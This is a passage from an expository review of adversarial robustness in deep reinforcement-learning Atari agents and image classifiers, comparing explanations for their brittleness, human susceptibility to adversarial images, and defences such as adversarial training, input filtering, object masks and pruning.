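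Later work disputes how much the result explains. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general descriptions of pictures from them alone, and concludes that it cannot. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many fragile features respond to small parts of things people also recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If so, the network's perception is closer to human perception than the word "imperceptible" suggests.

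In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a way to distinguish fragile features from faults in one network. They trained four more copies of a classifier from different random starting weights. If noise computed for the first network also changes the copies' answers, it has probably altered a feature that all of them learned from the data. They call noise that fools only the first network an adversarial bug.

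A sizable share of successful attacks were bugs when budgets were small, but most attacks altered shared features when budgets were larger. The bugs were also easy to undo. Slightly cropping, rotating, flipping or recolouring pictures made to fool only one network returned about 86% of them to their original label, compared with under 5% of pictures from an ordinary attack.

The evidence from games is less direct than this evidence from image classifiers. Korkmaz argues that if one fixed perturbation pushes an agent toward the same action in many different situations, it probably corresponds to a feature that the agent uses to choose that action. In Bank Heist, 38% of the redirected choices went to a single action, compared with about 6% if they had been spread evenly over the game's actions, of which there are at least 17. In Time Pilot the figure was only 18.5%. A fixed perturbation could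 also favour one output without involving any learned feature, as the *CopyCAT* masks did with an untrained network.

The distinction that Crawford and colleagues draw may help explain why, in Korkmaz's tests, sparse perturbations transferred between games more reliably than the smallest ones. The smallest perturbations may more often depend on faults specific to one network, though nobody has run the four-copy test on game agents.

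Shortcuts are another explanation. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines them as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. The paper describes rats that seemed to distinguish the colours of a maze's walls but were smelling the paint, and could no longer tell the walls apart once the experimenters controlled for smell. The Pong agents also lost a cue they depended on, but they could have used the ball instead, whereas the rats apparently could not use the colours.

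The third explanation is that the agents trained on a single game that never varied, so how they behave in any other version is a matter of luck. These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Computed noise | Pixel shifts | Reversed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile features | Harmful patterns carry over to separately trained networks | Harm if the features depend on exact pixel positions | No prediction about the first move, because the picture is the same |
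| Shortcuts | Harm if the noise imitates or hides the cue | Harm only if the shift separates the cue from the right action | No special prediction |
| A single unvarying game | No reason why computed noise should do more harm than random noise | Harm is possible from any unfamiliar layout, and varied training should reduce it | Failure, because the controls never varied |

Each explanation fits some of the evidence. The first fits the finding that noise that fools one network can also fool another. The second fits the attack that painted a fake ball in Pong. The third fits the shifted shields, but not every unfamiliar change hurts performance. DQN kept playing when all the bricks in Breakout turned red. In Boxing, when the two fighters swapped starting positions, DQN fell from 92 points to 47 and C51 from 77 to −16, while IMPALA stayed at 94.

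The explanations can also be true at the same time. A network can use the opponent's paddle in Pong as a shortcut only because the opponent behaves the same way in every training game.

### Adversarial images and human vision

Experiments with photographs suggest that people are susceptible to computed noise, though much less so than neural networks. The argument from brittleness assumes that people are immune. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) computed noise to fool a group of image classifiers and added it to photographs. They showed people each picture for less than a tenth of a second, followed by a patterned mask, and asked them to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

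People made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same noise turned upside down. The flipped noise served as a control because it degrades the picture just as much but no longer lines up with its contents. However, the noise changed pixels by up to 32 grey levels, so it was not faint.

In *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit. People saw two versions of one photograph, each altered toward a different class, and chose which looked more like a cat, for example. Their choices leaned slightly in the direction the noise was designed to produce, even when no pixel had changed by more than two grey levels. Most people would see no difference between the versions and feel that they were guessing.

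These effects are tiny compared with an agent that goes from winning Pong to losing every point. But the comparison favours people, because nobody can compute a gradient through a human brain. The researchers had to compute the noise on artificial networks and then test it on people, so the human results resemble those of a black-box attack. Noise designed for the human visual system might have a larger effect. It is fairer to compare the human results with those for noise transferred between agents, which still cut scores in most of the games that Huang and colleagues tested.

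A game-playing agent that chooses fifteen actions a second has about 67 milliseconds for each, close to the brief exposures in the 2018 experiment. But a human player sees a continuous stream of pictures and can correct a mistake about one frame when the next appears.

Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. Competence in Human–Machine Comparisons*, uses the distinction between competence and performance from linguistics to make comparisons between people and machines fairer. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. For example, a tired person may stumble over a sentence without having forgotten the grammar. Firestone recommends giving people and machines the same constraints before attributing a difference in performance to a difference in competence.

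The usual comparison in Atari does not follow this advice. People can learn during the test, see the full colour screen, and have a lifetime of experience with moving objects. In a matched test, people would play from the same 84-by-84 grey picture the agents receive, and experimenters would then change a colour or shift the shields. If people's scores dropped too, the poor picture would explain part of the agents' drop in score.

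Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed people photographs and patterns that fool classifiers and asked them to guess which label a machine had chosen. People picked the machine's label more often than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) replied that the agreement was much weaker and more variable than reported, and that it depended on which images and labels the experimenters offered. So people can sometimes recognise what a classifier responded to, but this is poor evidence that people and classifiers perceive images alike.

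A defender of the agents could also use the distinction to excuse any failure by blaming the test conditions, so it needs a test that removes the constraint. For Pong, a researcher could freeze the DQN's image-processing layers and train a small readout to predict the ball's height from their output. If the readout succeeds while the opponent stands still, the network still encodes the ball's position and the fault lies in how later layers use it. If the readout fails, the network no longer encodes that position.

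### Separating sight from habit

Blüml and colleagues' tests with different inputs already make it possible to roughly separate failures caused by how objects look from other failures. Some of their PPO agents received only plain white boxes in place of the objects. If a failure disappears with this input, the pixel-based agent probably had trouble with how the objects looked, and if it remains, it has another cause.

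| Game and alteration | Ordinary pixels | Plain boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball recoloured | 391 → 4 | 259 → 256 |
| Boxing, player recoloured | 99 → −1 | 96 → 96 |
| River Raid, colours changed | 16,186 → 368 | 7,958 → 7,850 |
| Pong, opponent stands still | 18 → −15 | 19 → 12 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 33 → 0 |

The first three failures concern perception in a fairly ordinary sense. A person recognises a boxer in a different colour as the same boxer, but the pixel-based agent had tied its play to one particular shade of grey. (The agents that received boxes had only a fifth as much training, which may explain their lower starting scores in some games. It can't explain why they were immune.)

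In Freeway, the agent given plain boxes as input failed completely when the cars stood still, even though it still received every car's position and had crossed the same road thousands of times. It had apparently learned movements that only worked in moving traffic. Pong is an intermediate case, because the form of the input influences which cue the agent learns to use.

The networks' play collapsed under Korkmaz's whole-screen shifts because they failed to process the picture. But when the shields were shifted, the networks may have both misread the picture and acted from habit.

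Faint computed noise is the strongest evidence for a difference in perception, because it changes neither the situation nor the right move, and a system with human eyesight would see the same picture as before. It is still unclear whether the network detects real patterns that people miss or its decisions are simply unstable for some inputs. Saying that it perceives something else in the game would be justified only if it detects such patterns.

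Reversed controls are the weakest evidence. One way to weigh a failure as evidence is to ask how much more likely it is if the agent perceives the game differently:

$$\frac{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{perceives differently})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{perceives as people do})}$$

An agent that saw as humans do would almost never fail because of noise below one grey level, so the likelihood ratio is large and such a failure is strong evidence that the agent sees differently. With swapped buttons in Pong, an agent with frozen weights would almost certainly fail even if it had perfect human eyesight. The ratio is therefore about 1, and the failure is almost no evidence about how the agent sees.

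## What makes agents less sensitive, and what it costs

A remedy for one kind of change may do nothing for another. For example, training an agent to withstand image noise can't help when someone reverses its controls, because the picture stays the same. Most remedies also have drawbacks, often a lower score in the normal game or a new weakness elsewhere.

### Penalising unstable decisions

Ordinary training corrects a DQN's action values only on the pictures it receives, and does nothing to keep them steady on slightly different ones. In 2020, Huan Zhang and colleagues added a penalty for unsteady values to double DQN, a version of DQN that is less prone to overestimating them. The result is called SA-DDQN. Let $a^*$ be the agent's preferred action on the true picture $s$, and $B(s)$ the set of all pictures within the budget. Korkmaz gives the penalty as

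$$R=\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*)\big],\;-c\Big\}$$

The inner part is the largest lead that any other action can have over $a^*$ on a perturbed picture. If this lead is positive, an attacker can change the agent's choice. Training lowers $R$ together with the usual error in the action values, and $R$ stops affecting training once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ on every picture within the budget.

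In the close decision between "up" at 0.62 and "down" at 0.60, if the noise can change the difference by 0.28, "down" leads by 0.26 in the worst case, so the penalty is 0.26. The network can reduce this penalty by becoming less sensitive to the pixels, but also by exaggerating the gap between two actions that are worth about the same. Korkmaz cites an earlier paper by the same author on inaccurate values for the lower-ranked actions in agents trained this way.

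PPO outputs probabilities, so its version of the penalty compares them directly:

$$\max_{\hat s\in B(s)} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi(\cdot\mid \hat s)\big)$$

Here $D$ measures how far two sets of probabilities differ. The penalty rewards only consistency, so an agent that pressed the same button whatever the picture would have a penalty of zero. The designer therefore has to give the penalty enough weight to affect training, but not so much that the agent stops using its input.

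Finding the worst picture exactly is impractical, so programs either search for a bad one or calculate limits that hold for all of them. Errors in this step are easy to miss. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) report in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* that the published code for the 2020 penalty implements one such search incorrectly, and that the code for later methods inherited the error.

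RADIAL, which Oikarinen and colleagues introduced in 2021, calculates the lowest and highest value each action could have within the budget. It penalises overlap between two actions' ranges, and the penalty is weighted more heavily the more the actions differ in value. Confusing an action worth 0.62 with one worth 0.10 is therefore penalised much more than confusing it with one worth 0.60.

### Training against an adversary

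These penalties apply to one picture at a time, but a small error can do more harm when it recurs throughout a game. Several later methods therefore estimate the harm an attack would do over many steps.

SA-ATLA trains a second agent to attack the first. The attacker's reward is the negative of the first agent's, and the two take turns learning. The attacker outputs a complete false observation, which in Atari would mean choosing 28,224 numbers at every decision. In PA-ATLA, the attacker only picks a harmful action, and a gradient step then finds noise that leads the agent to take it. WocaR-RL has no second agent but trains an extra network to estimate the return under the worst noise.

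Andam and colleagues' own method, Advis, needs neither. It reuses games that the agent has already played and calculates how much each would count if an attacker had been interfering. The weight of a recorded stretch of play is

$$\rho_t=\prod_{k=0}^{t}\frac{\pi_{\text{worst}}(a_k\mid s_k)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_k\mid s_k)}$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that played and $\pi_{\text{worst}}$ approximates the same policy under the worst noise. If noise could lower the probability of a good action from 0.8 to 0.6, that action multiplies the weight by 0.75. After three such actions the weight is 0.42, and after a hundred it is about 3 × 10⁻¹³, which is too small to learn from. Andam and colleagues therefore use short stretches of play and raise the noise budget gradually during training.

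Too strong an attacker can also stop the agent from learning anything. The reward-preserving attacks of Schott and colleagues avoid this by keeping a share α of the reward within reach. The choice of α also sets how much normal performance the agent should give up for safety. Leaving out a small correction, a safer action becomes preferable when its advantage under the worst attack exceeds

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\text{(what it costs in the normal game)}$$

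With α = 0.3, giving up one point in the normal game is worthwhile if it saves more than 0.43 points under the worst attack. With α = 0.8, it has to save more than four points. Schott and colleagues report that intermediate values of α preserved the agent's normal performance and gave better results than training with noise of a fixed or randomly chosen strength.

### Scores with and without attack

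Andam and colleagues compared six methods on three simulated robots that run or hop. The agents received lists of sensor readings instead of pictures, and all used PPO and a small network with two layers of 64 units. The table gives the score without an attack and the lowest score under any attack. Training time is for HalfCheetah, relative to ordinary PPO.

| Method | HalfCheetah, normal / attacked | Hopper, normal / attacked | Walker2d, normal / attacked | Training time |
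|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-Reg (the 2020 penalty) | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 | 1.9 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 | 2.0 |
| SA-ATLA | 5,401 / 343 | 3,261 / 869 | 6,132 / 222 | 2.1 |
| PA-ATLA | 4,294 / 1,934 | 3,106 / 615 | 5,781 / 1,624 | 3.9 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 | 2.1 |
| Advis | 4,781 / 4,111 | 2,600 / 1,569 | 4,627 / 2,155 | 1.4 |

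Advis had the highest score under attack on all three robots, but its normal score on Hopper and Walker2d was more than a quarter below the best. WocaR-RL had the best normal score on HalfCheetah and Walker2d and the worst score under attack on both. A low normal score doesn't guarantee protection, since RADIAL did poorly on Walker2d both with and without an attack.

Some of the differences are small compared with the spread of the results. On HalfCheetah, Advis and RADIAL differ by 83 points under attack, while their standard deviations are 729 and 533. Andam and colleagues also chose each method's settings using the same attacks they report results for, which probably inflates every method's results. The table has no ordinary PPO agent, so it doesn't show how much each method improves on having no defence.

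Their test of the attackers may be more useful than the ranking. They tested each agent against 2,328 trained attackers, where earlier studies typically used 30 to 200. When they tried 432 versions of one attack on six defended agents, the versions that most damaged one agent were mostly not those that most damaged another. A defence can therefore look strong because the researcher tuned the attacks on a different agent. The testing took about 8,300 processor-hours per robot.

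### What the word "robust" covers

Korkmaz tested whether SA-DDQN and RADIAL agents also withstand ordinary changes to the picture, such as blur, a slight rotation or a shift of one or two pixels. Korkmaz compared these agents with an ordinary double DQN agent in Bank Heist and Pong. An impact of 1 again means the largest possible loss.

| Change | Bank Heist: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary | Pong: SA-DDQN | RADIAL | Ordinary |
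|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Compression artefacts | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Change of perspective | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Blur | 0.003 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Rotation | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Shift | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Performance collapsed in nearly all the agents, regardless of how they were trained. The main exception was SA-DDQN under blur in Bank Heist, which lost almost nothing. Training against noise gave no protection against shifts.

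Korkmaz goes further and concludes that ordinary training produces *more* robust agents. The evidence for this comes from tests that varied the strength of each change. The table doesn't support it, because the differences there are tiny and the largest ones favour SA-DDQN. When Korkmaz raised the brightness of every pixel by between 3.1 and 20, the adversarially trained agent lost almost all of its performance, while the ordinary agent's loss was negligible.

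A network with two input pixels shows how this can happen. Suppose ordinary training gives the pixels weights of +5 and −5. Noise of size ε can change the output by up to 10ε, but brightening both pixels equally has no effect because the weights cancel. Now suppose training against noise leaves a weight of +1 on one pixel and 0 on the other. The network is ten times less sensitive to noise, but brightening both pixels now changes its output.

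Korkmaz offers a similar explanation in terms of spatial frequency. Computed noise mainly adds fine detail, whereas a change in brightness affects the whole picture, so training against computed noise may leave the agent more exposed to brightness changes. SA-DDQN's resistance to blur fits this explanation, since blur removes fine detail, but RADIAL's failure under the same blur does not.

A claim that an agent is "robust" should therefore state the kind and size of change it covers. A guarantee for noise of up to one grey level doesn't cover a shifted shield, because the shift changes the pixels at the shield's edge by far more than that. Calling such an agent "certified robust" without stating that limit can lead people to expect protection that nobody has tested.

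### Filtering the input during play

An approach that takes less computation leaves the agent unchanged and filters each observation before the agent receives it. The RoAd-RL benchmark by Mohan and colleagues includes seven such filters. One averages the last three observations, one takes the median of the last five, and another rounds every value to one of 16 levels. Some common filters did more harm than the attacks, but averaging over time consistently did well.

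Averaging works because noise computed separately for each observation partly cancels out, but it doesn't remove a fixed pattern, since the average of three identical patterns is the same pattern. RoAd-RL's attacks also compute their noise for the policy without the filter, which makes the noise easier for the filter to counter.

Averaging would cause more problems on a game screen than for the agents in this benchmark, which received only 8 or 25 numbers as input. Three averaged pictures of Pong contain three faint balls, and their average position is one decision out of date. If the ball moves two pixels per frame and the agent decides every four frames, that position is eight pixels behind the real ball.

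Rounding should suit Atari better than photographs. With 16 levels, each step is 0.067, so a change of 0.001 disappears unless the pixel is very close to the border between two levels. Atari games use large areas of flat colour, and most colours will not be near a border. But if a colour is near one, the noise can move the whole area by a full step.

### Training on shifted pictures

Random shifts address sensitivity to position more directly. During training, the program moves each picture a few pixels in a random direction and keeps the same target for the action values. The agent then learns to choose the same action when the screen shifts slightly. All four stacked frames have to move together, or the ball would appear to jump.

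If training shifts the shrunken observation by up to four pixels in each direction, every picture has 9 × 9 = 81 versions. The 2013 Atari network has a combined stride of 8, so the nine positions along each axis cover every alignment of the picture with the network's grid. The fully connected layer also receives each object in a wider range of places. Korkmaz's shifts of one or two pixels would fall inside the training range, so an agent trained this way ought to withstand them.

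The agent is less certain to cope when only the shields move. This changes the distance between the shields and the player's gun, which moving the whole screen does not. The agent has therefore practiced with shields in new places on the screen, but not with this new arrangement.

Training on shifted pictures may not be enough to remove the sensitivity. Azulay and Weiss tested photo classifiers that had been trained on random crops, and one-pixel shifts still often changed their answers for unusual pictures. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues write that methods of this kind need extensive tuning and struggle outside the conditions of training, but they compare different inputs and do not test this claim. Korkmaz's agents were not trained on shifted pictures either, so their collapse is not evidence against such training.

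Shifting a training picture by four pixels can push objects at the border out of view, and a mirrored picture would need a different action, so the designer has to choose changes that leave the right move the same. Training on shifted pictures also doesn't teach an agent to handle reversed controls.

Developers can also train agents on altered versions of the game itself. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may then overfit to the particular variations in HackAtari, making HackAtari less useful as a test. The best check would be to test agents on alterations their designers had never used.

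### Objects in place of pixels

Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues removed details from the picture instead of adding variety to it. A separate program finds the objects, and the agent receives a picture with everything else blanked out. The objects can appear as the game draws them, as plain white boxes, as boxes shaded by type, or on a separate layer for each type.

In the HackAtari study's Pong test with a motionless opponent, PPO kept 12 points with plain boxes and fell to −15 with ordinary pixels, but the two agents had unequal training. Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues provide a fairer comparison, with 40 million frames of training for every agent and the usual random repetition of actions:

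| Input | Normal Pong | Opponent stands still |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | 16.9 | −7.1 |
| Objects as drawn | 18.3 | 12.1 |
| Plain boxes | 19.0 | 11.6 |
| Boxes shaded by type | 19.3 | 2.6 |
| Separate layer for each type | 19.3 | 16.9 |
| List of object properties | 18.8 | −19.3 |

The advantage of plain boxes is smaller than the first comparison suggests, but still large. More information about the objects did not always help. Boxes shaded by type did worse than plain ones, and the list of properties did worst.

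Other games show what masks protect against and what they cost. These scores come from tests without random repetition of actions.

| Game and alteration | Ordinary pixels | Plain boxes | Layer for each type |
|---|---|---|---|
| River Raid, colours changed | 7,849 → 393 | 8,077 → 8,179 | 7,954 → 7,995 |
| River Raid, river made straight | 7,849 → 6,689 | 8,077 → 2,705 | 7,954 → 2,932 |
| Amidar, enemies drawn as pigs | 565 → 555 | 520 → 531 | 526 → 108 |
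| Ms. Pac-Man, second maze | 3,174 → 168 | 4,833 → 426 | 7,188 → 264 |

An agent that receives plain boxes plays as before when the colours change, because the boxes carry no colour. But in River Raid, the masks also remove the river. The agent can learn the river's course by playing and come to rely on memory, and its score drops by two thirds when the course changes. The pixel agent, which still receives the riverbanks, loses only 15%.

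In Amidar, the player must visit every part of a grid while avoiding enemies. The performance of the agent with separate layers collapsed when the enemies became pigs, probably because the program no longer put them on the layer the agent had learned to avoid. The agent that saw plain boxes didn't have this problem because the boxes carry no labels.

Masks did not prevent losses when shields were shifted, and they helped little when the game's dynamics changed, such as when the cars in Freeway stopped. They also need a program that finds objects reliably, which is much easier in Atari than in a street scene. Training with separate layers took six to ten hours per run, compared with two to four hours for ordinary pixels or simpler masks.

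The form of the policy also affects sensitivity. SCoBots, which choose moves with a readable decision tree, lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games in the HackAtari study. In Freeway, their score rose from 30 to 41 when the cars stopped. The tradeoff was weaker play. In Breakout, they scored 21 points before any change, compared with 391 for PPO with pixels.

### Larger and smaller networks

IMPALA lost less than the other pixel-based agents on average. Blüml and colleagues did not separately test the features they credit for this, such as its V-trace correction. They also had to run IMPALA on a different computer with a different software package for the games, which could also explain the difference.

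Whatever helped IMPALA with new positions did not make it insensitive to shades of grey. It kept its 94 points in Boxing when the fighters swapped places. In Fishing Derby, a fishing contest between two players, it went from 34 points to 27 when the fish changed sides, while DQN fell from 32 to −90 and PPO from 41 to −98. But IMPALA fell from 94 to −3 in Boxing when its boxer changed colour, and from 17,421 to 721 in River Raid when the colours changed. V-trace can't be the only way to cope with new positions, since i-DQN, which does not use it, still scored 20 in the altered Fishing Derby.

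Two versions of Freeway with stopped cars suggest that luck plays a part as well:

| Agent | Cars moving | All cars stopped at the edge | All cars stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 27 | 6 | 0 |
| C51 | 32 | 34 | 0 |
| i-DQN | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| M-DQN | 34 | 40 | 0.4 |
| PPO | 31 | 39 | 8 |
| IMPALA | 33 | 11 | 35 |

Both alterations should make crossing the road easier. If Blüml and colleagues had tested only the first, M-DQN and PPO would have looked adaptable and IMPALA brittle, but the second reverses that order.

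A study could isolate the cause by training PPO and IMPALA with both the standard network and IMPALA's larger one. If the larger network made agents less sensitive under either training method, the network would be the cause. Each of the four combinations would need several training runs, because separate runs of the same method can produce agents that behave differently.

Size alone is unlikely to be the answer, since removing parts of a network can also help. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, studied pruning, which sets some of a trained network's weights to zero. Their guarantee limits the return an attacker can take away to

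$$\alpha\,c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha=2\Big[1+\frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\Big]R_{\max}$$

In this formula, α is a constant unrelated to Schott's, $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $c$ depends on the type of policy. $\tilde L$, the product of the sizes of the layers' weights, is an upper limit on how strongly the output can react to the input. Setting a weight to zero cannot increase $\tilde L$, so pruning cannot loosen the guarantee.

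This does not fully prove the claim in the paper's title. Suppose a network has two routes from the same pixel to the output, with weights of +5 and −5. They cancel, so noise in that pixel has no effect. Pruning one route lowers the calculated limit on how much the output can change, but the output now changes by five times the noise.

The guarantee is also very loose. With γ = 0.99, α is about 19,800 times $R_{\max}$, but no attack could reduce the return by more than 200 times $R_{\max}$. The guarantee is therefore informative only if $c\,\tilde L\,\varepsilon$ is below about 0.01.

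Pruning has better experimental support. On the same three kinds of robot that Andam and colleagues used, moderate pruning improved certified robustness by up to 25% while the agents kept at least 95% of their normal performance. It is unknown whether this carries over to Atari networks, which have much larger inputs.

### Players built on pretrained models

Large pretrained models could make agents less sensitive. A vision network trained on millions of varied pictures may recognise an object in a new shade or position. A multimodal language model can also keep a record of its button presses in its context. A DQN has no such record and would need one to detect reversed controls.

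Better vision alone would not make agents robust. Even DINOv2 sometimes changed its answer after a one-pixel shift. The Pong agent given exact object positions had better information than any vision network could supply, yet it lost badly when the opponent stood still. A policy trained on top of a pretrained vision network, but only on normal Pong, could develop the same weakness.

Language models may be more useful for setting goals. In Kangaroo, for example, agents never learned to reach the joey. Blüml and colleagues suggest that a language model's common sense could help by turning a description of the objects on the screen into extra rewards. An agent might then earn rewards for climbing toward the joey even after the monkeys were gone.

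The HackAtari scores don't include any player built on a multimodal language model, so they can't show whether such a player would handle these changes better. Benchmarks of unfamiliar games, such as ARC-AGI-3, can't show this either, because the model has no old habit to overcome. A researcher could test reversed controls by swapping two buttons without warning and timing the player's recovery. To test pixel shifts, the model should play both the original and the shifted game many times with the same instructions, because its play can vary between attempts even when nothing on the screen has changed.
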